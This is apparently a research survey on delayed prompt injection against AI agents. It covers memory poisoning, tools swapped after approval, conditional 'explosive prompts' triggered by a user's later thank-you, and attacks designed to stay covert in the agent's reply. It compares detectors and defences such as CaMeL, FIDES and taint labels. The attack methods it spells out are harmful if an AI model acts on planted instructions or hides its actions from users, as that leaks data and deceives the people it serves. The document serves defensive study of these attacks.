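| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
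| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 100% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models differed in what they wrote to memory. Both Claude models left the token out of their summaries. Every token that reached memory also reached the outgoing call.

Wang suggests that Claude filters attacks when it writes to memory but not when it reads from it, but this is doubtful. The evidence for it is that Haiku 4.5 carried out the attack in two of three runs when GPT-4o mini had written the memory. However, in a separate test where the attack text was already in memory, Haiku 4.5 read it 20 times and never acted on it.

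Haiku 4.5 also does not always filter what it writes. In Leong's main runs, the user had asked it to save compliance rules, and it stored the attacker's address in 31 of 40. A model may drop an odd instruction from a summary but still save the same kind of instruction when its task is to save rules.

Separate filters on memory writes have a mixed record too. In Wang's tests, which had only three runs per condition, a keyword filter stopped every attack that arrived in a PDF but failed to stop those that arrived through a web page. *MemPoison* (2026) finds that existing write-time defences are much less effective when the stored records are not openly corrupt, for example when a record does harm only in a particular later context. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that defences against ordinary prompt injection only partly cover memory attacks.

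### Tools that change after approval

A tool's provider can also create a delay by offering a harmless tool, waiting for users to approve it and then changing it. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing the Model Context Protocol, explains that client software often remembers an approval by the tool's name and does not recheck the full definition before each call. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, adds that current clients do not alert users when a definition changes.

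A calendar provider could pass a company's security review and months later change its tool's description to request the text of related emails. The client could detect this by storing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved tool definition, and ask the user to approve the tool again if the hash changes. But the tool's code runs on the provider's server, so the provider could change the code without changing the definition or its hash.

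A tool can even change during one session. WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to a visiting agent. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, assume that the attacker controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising component. In one attack, the script removes a legitimate tool and registers a malicious one under the same name. They tried this at four moments:

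| When the script replaced the tool | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Before the agent loop started | 100% |
| After the agent listed the tools, before the model's first decision | 0% |
| After the model chose a tool, before the call went out | 0% |
| After the first tool call | 0% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the replacement must come before the tool's first call. The two middle rows suggest a stricter limit, because those replacements also came before the first call and failed. But the main experiment is evidence against a stricter limit, because the attack succeeded 94% of the time across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash even though the script waited for a trigger condition after the task had begun. The results consistently show that replacing a tool after its first use is too late, but the exact cut-off is unclear.

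Another attack added a malicious tool without changing the legitimate ones, and the tool's description presented it as a required step. Timing mattered less for this attack, which succeeded 82% of the time when the tool appeared before the agent had handled sensitive data and still succeeded 28% of the time when it appeared just before the final action. It was also harder to notice because agents completed the user's task in 81% of runs, compared with 18% when the script replaced a tool.

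Two simple rules stopped the study's five main attacks from sending data to the attacker, though agents still called the target tool in most attempts. One rule tied each tool name to the website that had registered it, and the other limited what data third-party tools could receive. The researchers report results with defences only for these five attacks. They used a software substitute for the browser's own WebMCP support, so the results may differ in Chrome.

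### State that changes between check and use

Sometimes the tool stays the same but the data it acts on changes. Suppose the office assistant reads a shared file, confirms that it contains nothing confidential and then sends it to the supplier. If someone replaces the file between the two calls, the assistant sends a document it has never checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The attacker only has to change the file at the right moment, without supplying an instruction or false message. Asking the user to confirm the email could increase the risk, because waiting for an answer leaves more time for the file to change.

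Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in 66 AgentDojo tasks and found a possible one in 56. Possible gaps are common because most useful tasks involve reading something and then acting on it. The researchers did not measure how many an attacker could exploit.

They tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor caught just 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans. Combining two tools into one operation worked better, because it removed the model's reasoning step between the check and the action. With all three in place, the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, and the share of completed runs with a flaw fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five.

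Browser agents have a related problem within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies pages that change after the agent picks a target but before it clicks, so the click does something else. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the flaw was exploitable in ten open-source browser agents and common on real websites. Fusing tools would not remove this delay, because the model must look at the page and choose a target before the browser can click.

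## Why a delay makes detection harder

To recognise a hijacked call, a detector usually needs both the attacker's text and the call it caused. In an immediate attack, these are often only a step or two apart. A delay can put a lot of unrelated work between them, so a detector that examines one moment in the run won't have both.

### What each detector can see

In the delayed attack, the office assistant reads the supplier's message at step 3 and writes its summary at step 9. After the user thanks it, the assistant finds the contract at step 10 and emails it to the supplier at step 11.

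An ingestion scanner checks message 3 before the model reads it, so it has the supplier's exact words but no action to compare them with. It must predict from the text alone whether those words will cause harm.

A call-level monitor checks the email at step 11. The assistant has permission to send mail, and the call comes straight after the user's thank-you message. Without the earlier conversation, the monitor can't rule out that this message was approval to send the contract.

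A reviewer with the whole history can see both the message and the email, but still has to connect them across two more messages, three calendar entries, a summary and a file search.

Let $i$ be the step at which the attacker's text arrives and $j$ the step of the harmful call. A detector that examines the current step and the $w$ steps before it has both pieces of evidence only when

$$j - i \leq w$$

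| Attack | Text arrives ($i$) | Contract sent ($j$) | Window needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| After the user says thank you | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| After three more nine-step requests and a thank-you | 3 | 38 | 35 |

A monitor that examines the previous five steps would have both the injected instruction and the resulting tool call in the immediate attack, but not in the delayed ones. A longer delay takes no extra effort from the attacker, but the defender has to process more history before every call. If the instruction stays in memory until a new session, as in Li and colleagues' Sleeper Attack, even the full record of the new conversation doesn't include the tool output that the instruction came from.

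Some detectors can't process a long history at all. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, tested detectors on runs of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that averaged about 60 recorded events. They excluded one detector, TS-Guard, because its 4,096-token limit was too small for the history behind a decision. Another detector, AgentDoG, truncated its input in 17.3% of the Claude Code cases and 42.2% of the Codex cases. Its accuracy was close to chance for both agents, so truncation was probably not its only problem.

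In one attacked run, an agent was checking a shop's refunds. The response to a legitimate refund included a false note claiming that an earlier refund to another customer had never arrived. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against real records, believed the note and paid $3,612.59 a second time, three significant steps after the note had appeared. A scanner would have read the note before there was a repeat refund to judge, and a review of the finished run would have come after the payment.

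Liu and colleagues therefore tested auditors that receive the history so far and must allow or block each pending action. Their benchmark has 3,112 such actions, from 479 successful attacks and 479 matching harmless runs. The table covers only the tool calls that all three auditors could judge, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the underlying model.

| Auditor | Harmful calls blocked (Claude Code / Codex) | Harmless calls blocked (Claude Code / Codex) |
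|---|---|---|
| Path-Aligned Attribution | 86.9% / 87.5% | 7.0% / 7.1% |
| ARGUS | 75.4% / 77.8% | 48.1% / 20.0% |
| VIGIL | 29.7% / 50.4% | 20.9% / 28.5% |

All three auditors had the relevant history, so the differences between their results come from how well they connected it to the pending call. Path-Aligned Attribution, the researchers' own method, traces which earlier text supplied each part of an action and which text guided the decision to take it. A simpler rule that blocked any action drawing on a source an attacker could have reached would have stopped 84% to 100% of the harmless actions, because legitimate work depends on the same sources.

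These results may somewhat overstate the new method's performance, since its designers also built the benchmark and included no attacks meant to mislead the auditor. The method also did worse on Codex with GPT-5.5, blocking 77.3% of harmful calls and 14.5% of harmless ones. The delays all fell within a single task, so the benchmark doesn't test how well auditors connect events across several user requests.

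### The same attacks with and without a delay

A scanner would not need a long window if it could recognise a delayed instruction on arrival. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents carry out such instructions and how well scanners find them. They use "explosive prompt" to mean a planted instruction with a condition that activates it later.

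They wrote 896 matched pairs of attacks. The two attacks in a pair had the same harmful goal, appeared in the same document and used the same AgentDojo environment. One gave a direct command, and the other made the command conditional on something the user would do later. Each test had two turns:

1. The user gave the agent a harmless task that required it to read the document.
2. The user sent a harmless message containing the trigger.

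Each attack in a pair got both turns, so the delayed version did not have an extra chance to work. An attack succeeded if the agent called the harmful tool and the call ran. These calls changed the contents of simulated bank accounts and mailboxes.

| Model | Direct command | Delayed command | Delayed command, harmful call in turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20, non-reasoning | 0.0% | 34.2% | 33.9% |
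| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Mean | 2.4% | 16.5% | 15.3% |

Delayed commands succeeded more often on every model, and for most models nearly all harmful calls came after the trigger. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which often acted in turn 1 without waiting for the condition, so some of its apparent vulnerability to delayed attacks was vulnerability to ordinary injection.

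Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that the models that best resist direct commands are the most susceptible to delayed ones. Grok-4.20 and Llama 3.1 70B fit this pattern, but the two Qwen models don't, since they also resisted every direct command yet rarely followed a delayed one. A model's training probably matters more than any general link between the two kinds of resistance. Most of the seven models tested are also well behind current ones.

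The triggers fell into three broad groups. Conversational closings, such as thanking the agent, worked best on nearly every model. On Grok-4.20, they succeeded in 59.6% of cases, compared with 19.3% for requests to perform a task and 2.3% for references to features of the message itself. On Llama 3.1 70B, the rates were 40.4%, 20.6% and 0.0%, respectively.

The researchers point out that users pay little attention at the end of a conversation. This would help an attacker avoid notice, but it can't explain why the calls happened in these tests, which had no real users. A more likely explanation is that the planted instruction is the only task left in the agent's context by then.

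### Nine production agents

Szczepaniak and colleagues also tested eight coding agents and Google Assistant, running 30 delayed and 30 direct attacks on each. For the coding agents, they put the attack text in the introductory file of a code repository. The user asked the agent to download and read the files, then sent a harmless follow-up containing the trigger. An attack counted as successful if data the researchers had planted reached their server. For Google Assistant, the attacks' goals included controlling devices and deleting calendar events.

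The success rate of delayed attacks ranged from 43% of trials on OpenAI Codex to 83% on Gemini CLI, with Claude Code at 50% and GitHub Copilot at 70%. Direct commands succeeded in 3% of trials on Gemini CLI and never worked on the other eight agents.

Thirty trials give only rough estimates. For Codex, the 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 61%. The interval for a direct attack that failed in all 30 trials reaches only 11%, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

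The tests ran Claude Code on Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex on a small GPT-5.4 model with little reasoning, and Gemini CLI on a Flash-Lite model. Results might be quite different with the strongest available models. The direct commands were simple, and the researchers acknowledge that a stronger or adaptive direct attack could narrow the gap.

### How existing scanners fared

Szczepaniak and colleagues set three injection detectors to flag at most 1% of harmless documents and measured how many delayed instructions each caught in ordinary documents. They then ran the detectors on tool outputs recorded from a Llama 3.3 70B agent and counted how many successful attacks each would have blocked.

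Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard classify the text itself. PIShield checks the internal activity of a separate language model for signs of an injection as that model processes the text.

| Detector | Delayed instructions caught in documents | Attack success in agent runs, as released | Attack success in agent runs, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 22.7% | 7.5% |
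| PIGuard | 40.5% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 9.7% | 29.2% |

The scanners rank in almost the opposite order on the two tests. PIShield caught the fewest delayed instructions in documents but blocked the most attacks in agent runs, where the text was largely structured tool data. A developer who chose a scanner by its document score alone could therefore choose the wrong one.

Retraining on delayed instructions greatly improved the two text classifiers. PIShield's result got worse, but the researchers had retrained it on shorter inputs than those in the agent runs, so they consider its original result of 9.7% more reliable.

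The retrained classifiers also learned a shortcut that makes them flag harmless text. At their default settings, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 47.2% of harmless Wikipedia passages and PIGuard flagged 39.2%, though neither had flagged any before retraining. An agent that reads reference material would often trigger false alarms.

### A scanner for delayed instructions

The researchers' scanner, DeFuse, looks for the wording of a conditional instruction. It divides a document into overlapping windows of 15 words, scores each window and uses the highest score as the document's score. This keeps the rest of a long message from diluting the score of a short instruction. DeFuse scans a typical document in about a millisecond, compared with 31 to 139 milliseconds for the other detectors.

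How much DeFuse reduces attacks depends heavily on how many false alarms a user will accept. In the agent runs, it cut the attack success rate from 34.3% to 3.0% when it was allowed to flag 5% of harmless tool outputs. With a stricter threshold that flagged 0.10% of them, the attack success rate was 25.8%. A version trained only on delayed attacks flagged 0.35% of harmless outputs and cut the attack success rate to 12.6%.

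An agent usually reads several documents for each request. If the false-positive rate is $\alpha$ per document and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ harmless documents is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^n$$

At $\alpha = 5\%$ and $n = 20$, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Even for the five-message office task, it is about 23%.

| False positives per document | Harmless 20-document tasks flagged | Attack success with DeFuse |
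|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 3.0% |
| 0.10% | 2% | 25.8% |

To flag only 1% of harmless 20-document tasks, the scanner would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per document. That is stricter than the setting at which about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. False positives may cluster in certain kinds of document, in which case more tasks would have no false alarms but others would have several.

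The harm a false alarm does also depends on how the system responds. Removing one suspicious passage may do no harm, but stopping the task at every alarm would make a scanner at the 5% setting almost unusable. Szczepaniak and colleagues applied the detectors to recorded runs, so they did not measure how many legitimate tasks an agent with DeFuse would complete.

Long documents cause the same problem within a single scan. If each of $N$ windows has a false-positive rate $p$, the chance of flagging a harmless document is $1-(1-p)^N$. A 2,000-word document with an inserted attack has 402 windows, so a 1% rate per window would flag about 98% of harmless documents that long. This is an approximation, because errors in overlapping windows aren't independent, but the measured false-positive rate also rose with length. At DeFuse's default threshold, it was 6.4% for 20-word documents, 85.6% for 500-word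 documents and 100% for 2,000-word documents.

A threshold set on emails also failed on longer material, flagging 46.0% of full Wikipedia articles and 83.9% of government reports, compared with 5.8% of harmless emails. DeFuse still gave nearly all documents with attacks higher scores than harmless ones, so a developer could recover much of its accuracy by raising the threshold for longer documents. To keep the error rate at 5% over 402 windows, the formula allows an error rate of only about 0.013% per window.

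Attackers who adapt are harder for DeFuse to catch. The researchers trained it on 70% of the phrases in their attack generator and tested it on attacks built from the other 30%. It caught 88.0% of these attacks with a false-positive rate of 4.7%, so it had not simply memorised the examples. But the researchers did not test attackers who deliberately reword the condition to evade detection. A planted false fact would be even harder to catch this way, because it may contain no condition.

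### Delay or unfamiliar wording

Adding a condition to a command changes both its timing and its wording. The matched pairs show that the two changes together help the attacker, but not how much each contributes. Models may resist a blunt command because their training included many similar examples, and follow a conditional one because it looks different.

Scanners seem to miss delayed instructions mostly because the wording is unfamiliar. They check each document when it arrives, so the length of the delay doesn't affect them, and the two text classifiers improved sharply after training on the new wording. Conditional text also isn't always harder to detect. Before retraining, PIGuard detected 47.1% of delayed instructions in one test and only 24.0% of direct ones.

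The evidence for the agents' models points more towards timing. Szczepaniak and colleagues used 2,002 pairs in a comparison that tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training to ignore instructions in retrieved data.

| Attack and timing | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command, either turn | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| Delayed command, harmful call in turn 1 | 12.0% | 0.0% |
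| Delayed command, harmful call in turn 2 | 17.1% | 11.8% |

The extra training stopped the model from acting on conditional text in turn 1, but was much less effective once the user had sent another message. The wording was the same in both turns, so unfamiliar wording alone doesn't easily explain the difference. By turn 2, the planted text was part of the conversation history, and the newest message came from the user, whom the model should normally obey.

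Further training on two-turn attacks reduced their success rate from 11.8% to 9.6% at best. The training used only 1,200 examples, so more might reduce the rate further, but the small improvement suggests that the problem is more than a lack of similar examples.

The comparison also shows how much the gap depends on the direct attack. On the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, direct commands succeeded 18.7% of the time and delayed ones 27.5%, a much smaller difference than in the seven-model test. A better experiment would add conditional commands whose condition is already true when the agent reads them, to test the unfamiliar wording without the delay.

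### Whether the user finds out

If every automatic check fails, the user may still notice that something went wrong. Most users see only the agent's final reply, so their chance of noticing depends on whether that reply mentions the attacker's action. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, call a successful attack covert if the reply does not reveal it and overt if it does. The ordinary attack success rate is the sum of the two:

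$$\text{ASR} = \text{CSR} + \text{OSR}$$

Here ASR is the attack success rate, CSR is the covert success rate and OSR is the overt success rate.

The researchers first examined 2,087 successful runs of existing attacks on AgentDojo. The agent returned to the user's task after the harmful call in 67.7% of the covert cases, but stopped after that call and wrote its reply in 70.9% of the overt cases. The researchers think this is because a reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last. If the assistant sends the contract and then adds the remaining calendar events, its reply is likely to be about the calendar.

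To test this, they designed an attack that directs the agent back to the user's task. They ran it on 949 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals, with no defences in the following results:

| Model | Attack success rate | Covert success rate | Share of successes that were covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
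| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |

ChatInject, an older attack, succeeded almost as often on Llama 3.3 70B, at 32.1%, but only 2.6% of runs were covert. When the researchers added the same instruction to return to the user's task, ChatInject's covert rate rose to 26.3%. This is good evidence that the order of the agent's work affects what it reports, though ChatInject's total success rate also rose, to 37.5%.

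Defences reduced the number of successful attacks without making the remaining ones easier to notice. Task Shield, which compares each proposed call with the user's request, cut the success rate of the new attack on Qwen3 235B from 55.4% to 11.2%. But nearly all of the remaining successes were covert (10.8% of all runs), meaning the user would have found no sign of the attack. Across the four models, 74% to 96% of the attacks that got past Task Shield were covert.

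GPT-4o judged whether each reply revealed the attack. In a sample of 500 successful attacks, it labelled 198 covert, and human reviewers labelled 201. The totals are close, but they don't show how often GPT-4o and the reviewers agreed on individual replies. The study also didn't ask real users to read the replies. A user could easily miss one sentence about an extra email, so the covert rate may understate how many attacks users would overlook.

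A larger competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), also required attackers to hide their work in most scenarios. They succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models.

Getting the agent to act was harder than hiding the attack afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 made the harmful call in 1% to 3% of attempts, compared with about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Claude Opus 4.5 made the call, its reply met the attacker's requirements 23.7% of the time, compared with about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues consider tool-call logs too long and complex for most users to check effectively.

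Both studies tested attacks within a single turn. When a delayed attack begins after the user says thank you, the agent has already finished the user's task and has no other work to return to. If Lee and colleagues' explanation is right, the agent's reply may be more likely to mention the harmful call, but a user who thinks the conversation is over may not read it.

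## Limiting what each tool call is permitted to do

Permission scoping limits what the agent can do, whatever it has read, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack as a detector does. The program around the model checks each proposed call against a set of rules and refuses any call they don't allow. If the office assistant can't send mail while it summarises messages, the supplier can't get the contract by email, however well the planted text is worded.

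Limiting what each tool call can do follows the principle of least privilege, which is that a program should have only the access its job requires. The principle is hard to apply to agents because their job changes with every request. A rule that permits everything a user might ask for usually permits more than any single task needs.

### Removing tools and limiting arguments

The coarsest limit removes whole tools, as does the tool filter that Debenedetti and colleagues included in AgentDojo in 2024. Before the agent starts, a language model lists the tools that the user's task needs, and the program withholds the rest. For the summary and calendar entries, the assistant would keep the tools for reading mail and creating events but lose those for searching files and sending mail.

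Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, ran one of AgentDojo's stronger attacks against GPT-4o, which succeeded 152 times without a defence and 20 times with the tool filter, after they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. But the filter ignores a call's arguments. If the user had also asked the assistant to email the summary to a manager, the filter would have kept the email-sending tool, and the assistant could then have emailed anyone.

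*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds rules about a tool call's arguments. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions, such as permitting Slack messages only to Alice. Ordinary software applies the rules and blocks any call that matches none of them. The agent then receives an error message and can continue with the user's task.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. Those rules may prove too narrow. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to do the jobs listed in an email, so nobody can know which tools it needs until it has read the email. The model can therefore propose new rules during the task. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. For each proposed policy $P'$, a logic solver checks whether

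$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A new policy takes effect automatically if it allows nothing that the old one did not. Any other change needs approval, so an attacker who fools the policy-writing model can't silently gain a new permission.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and roughly maintained utility. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The software in these tests automatically approved every expansion of permissions to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore had no effect, and the low rates depended on the policy-writing model rarely proposing permissions the attacker wanted. Attacks aimed at that model raised the success rate only slightly.

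The first policy did most of the work. With updates switched off, the AgentDojo rate was already down to 2.5%.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, makes the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything an outsider might have written. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, a design by the software developer Simon Willison. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its main parts:

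- A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the untrusted data.
- A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and extracts information from it. It has no tools.
- An interpreter runs the program and makes the calls. It records where each value came from and who may read it.
- Security policies use those records to allow or refuse each call.

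For the office assistant, the program might look like this:

```
for id in the five messages:
    text = read_mail(id)
    meeting = quarantined_model("Extract the meeting, if any", text)
    if meeting exists:
        create_event(meeting.title, meeting.time)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these messages", all texts)
```

The supplier's text can't cause a file search or an outgoing email, because the program never makes those calls. It also can't add a guest to the budget review, because the program never fills in the guest argument.

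*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can make only the calls its program provides for, and that only trusted information, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions, determines that program. If a developer also writes security policies, CaMeL enforces them on the data that goes into each call. Without those policies, the guarantee covers which calls the agent can make but not the data in those calls.

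This leaves several gaps:

- The supplier can still influence which branch of the program runs. In the example, its message determines whether the assistant creates an event. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering.
- The supplier chooses the title and time of its own event, and it can distort the summary. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the final answer, so a summary could pass a planted instruction to a human reader.
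- The interpreter misses some indirect influence. Suppose a program sets the recipient to Alice and changes it to Bob only if a message is urgent. If the message isn't urgent, "Alice" can keep its trusted label even though the message decided the matter.
- An observer may learn secrets from how often a loop runs, how long a step takes or whether it causes an error.
- CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and the policies are correct. *SoK* (2026) adds that several permitted data flows can still combine into a harmful one.

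Branch steering probably matters more in longer tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. In 24 of the 40 branches, a language model's output determined which path the program took.

### Plans that cross from one agent to another

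CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents direct other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. In the applicant database, they planted an instruction to email a copy to an outside address.

The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their original programs, but the orchestrator included the summary in its written instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model treated the whole instruction as a trusted request and added the email to its program. The agent then followed that program and leaked the data.

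Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives an agent two separate inputs. One holds the instruction, and the other holds data that the privileged model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool output. The researchers tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases for each model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
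| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers used no security policies, so these results come from the fixed plans alone. The benchmark is too easy to show much about the newest models, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any added defense.

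CaMeLoT, another successor, checks the whole program before any tool runs. CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a map of its possible paths and use a model checker to search those paths for rule violations. One rule forbids any path on which a payment's recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. If a program breaks a rule, the privileged model receives the offending path and can try again. The map simplifies loops, so the checker may reject some safe programs.

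### Tracking untrusted data

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent works. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. Anything derived from a mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Readers combine in a similarly cautious way. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ may read one document and $B$, $C$ and $D$ may read another, the permitted readers of a text based on both are

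$$\{A,B,C\} \cap \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}$$

FIDES can then enforce two kinds of rule. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted information led to it, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read that data. The second rule would stop the assistant from sending the contract to the supplier even if the supplier's text had caused the model to attempt it.

Simple tracking soon becomes too restrictive because once the assistant has read message 3, its whole context is untrusted, and so is every later call. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted outputs in variables. The planning model receives a variable's name and can pass it to another tool without the contents entering its context. A developer can therefore require an email's recipient to come from trusted data but allow untrusted text in the body.

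When the plan depends on a message's content, FIDES can query an isolated model with a question that has a restricted answer, such as whether the message proposes a meeting. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, though an attacker can still influence which answer the model gives.

Attacks succeeded 152 times without a defence and zero times against FIDES with its rules switched on. With the rules off, 21 succeeded, about as many as with the tool filter, because the planning model could open the variables and read the attacker's text. The zero excludes three successes that AgentDojo recorded against FIDES and the researchers discounted after inspection. Across all the systems, the discounted cases included actions that the researchers' policy permitted.

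### A policy for the office assistant

A short policy can combine most of these limits:

```
# For this request only
offer the model: read_mail, create_event
allow read_mail(id)                      if id is one of the five messages
allow create_event(title, time, guests)  if the user named every guest
block every other call

# In every turn and every session
when outside text enters the context:  context = UNTRUSTED
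when the agent saves a note:           note.label = context
when the agent reads a note:           if note.label == UNTRUSTED:

context = UNTRUSTED
before search_files or send_mail:      if context == UNTRUSTED:

ask the user to approve
```

The mail program sets the UNTRUSTED label from the sender's address, so the supplier can't remove it by imitating a colleague in the body of a message. The table applies the policy to the altered chains from earlier sections:

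| What the supplier's text causes | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant searches files for contracts | Stopped | The request doesn't need file search |
| Assistant adds the supplier to the budget review | Stopped | The user named no guests |
| Assistant sends message 5 to the supplier | Stopped | The request doesn't need outgoing mail |
| Assistant creates the supplier's event early | Gets through | The policy doesn't set an order |
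| Assistant never reads messages 4 and 5 | Gets through | The policy can block calls but can't require them |
| Assistant moves the planning meeting to Thursday | Gets through | Any time is a permitted argument |
| Assistant sends the contract after the user's thank-you | Needs approval | The context is still untrusted |
| Assistant sends the contract in a later session | Needs approval | The saved note is still untrusted |

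A fixed plan would handle some of the cases that get through. The CaMeL-style program above reads all five messages and extracts each meeting separately, so a false correction in message 3 can't change the date extracted from message 2. The supplier could still title its own event "planning meeting" and add a second, false entry to the calendar.

### When the call comes a turn or a session later

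If the program sets the new turn's permissions from the user's latest message alone, the attack fails because "thank you" needs no tools. If every message makes all the tools available again, as under Gemini's same-turn rule, only the label on the context can block the attack.

CaMeL has a similar problem. To interpret the user's second message, the privileged model needs the assistant's earlier summary, but that summary contains text derived from the supplier's message. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that such outputs should stay out of the context for later requests. That is safer, but without the summary, the assistant may be unable to identify which meeting the user means by "move the second meeting".

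AgentDojo covers only single runs, so the results for Progent, CaMeL and FIDES on it don't measure any of this. *PerMIT* (2026) argues that defences confined to one turn are not enough for agents with persistent memory.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests the longer delay directly. An email assistant reads one malicious message, and the attacker's instruction enters its memory. After up to 100 harmless sessions, the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. The attack succeeds if the assistant then emails the user's details to the attacker. An automated search refines the attack text for each memory design and defence.

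One of their defences uses almost the same rules as the second half of the policy above. A session becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory, and stays tainted until it ends. The assistant can't send any mail during a tainted session, and anything it saves during that session is tainted too.

This defense provably works. The planted instruction can act only if the assistant retrieves it. The assistant saved it after reading the inbox, so it carries a taint label. Retrieving it therefore taints the new session, and the program then blocks outgoing mail. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. Utility is the average over seven kinds of harmless task.

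| Memory design | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, taint labels | Utility, no defence | Utility, taint labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of saved facts | 85% | 0% | 74% | 51% |
| Facts extracted by a model | 80% | 0% | 94% | 65% |
| Search over past conversations | 85% | 0% | 99% | 71% |
| Long conversation history | 100% | 0% | 86% | 57% |

This is good evidence that taint labels can survive a long delay, as long as the software labels everything correctly. If the agent copies tainted text into an entry marked as clean, the proof no longer applies. *MemLineage* (2026), which also labels memory entries, points out that an attacker who can write directly to the memory store may change the labels unless cryptography protects them.

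The restriction made two of the seven kinds of task fail completely, including replying to an email with words the user had supplied. Under a weaker rule, the assistant remembers only what the user typed. This rule kept 89% utility with search over past conversations and let 5% of attacks succeed, but the assistant usually forgot its own earlier suggestions.

Das and colleagues label whole sessions, which is the coarsest form of taint tracking. Finer labels like those in FIDES might allow the user's own reply and still block the attacker's email, but Das and colleagues don't test such labels with memory.

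### Rules about combining capabilities

Most users can't write policies like these, and many connect tools from several providers. Two simpler rules tell them which combinations to avoid.

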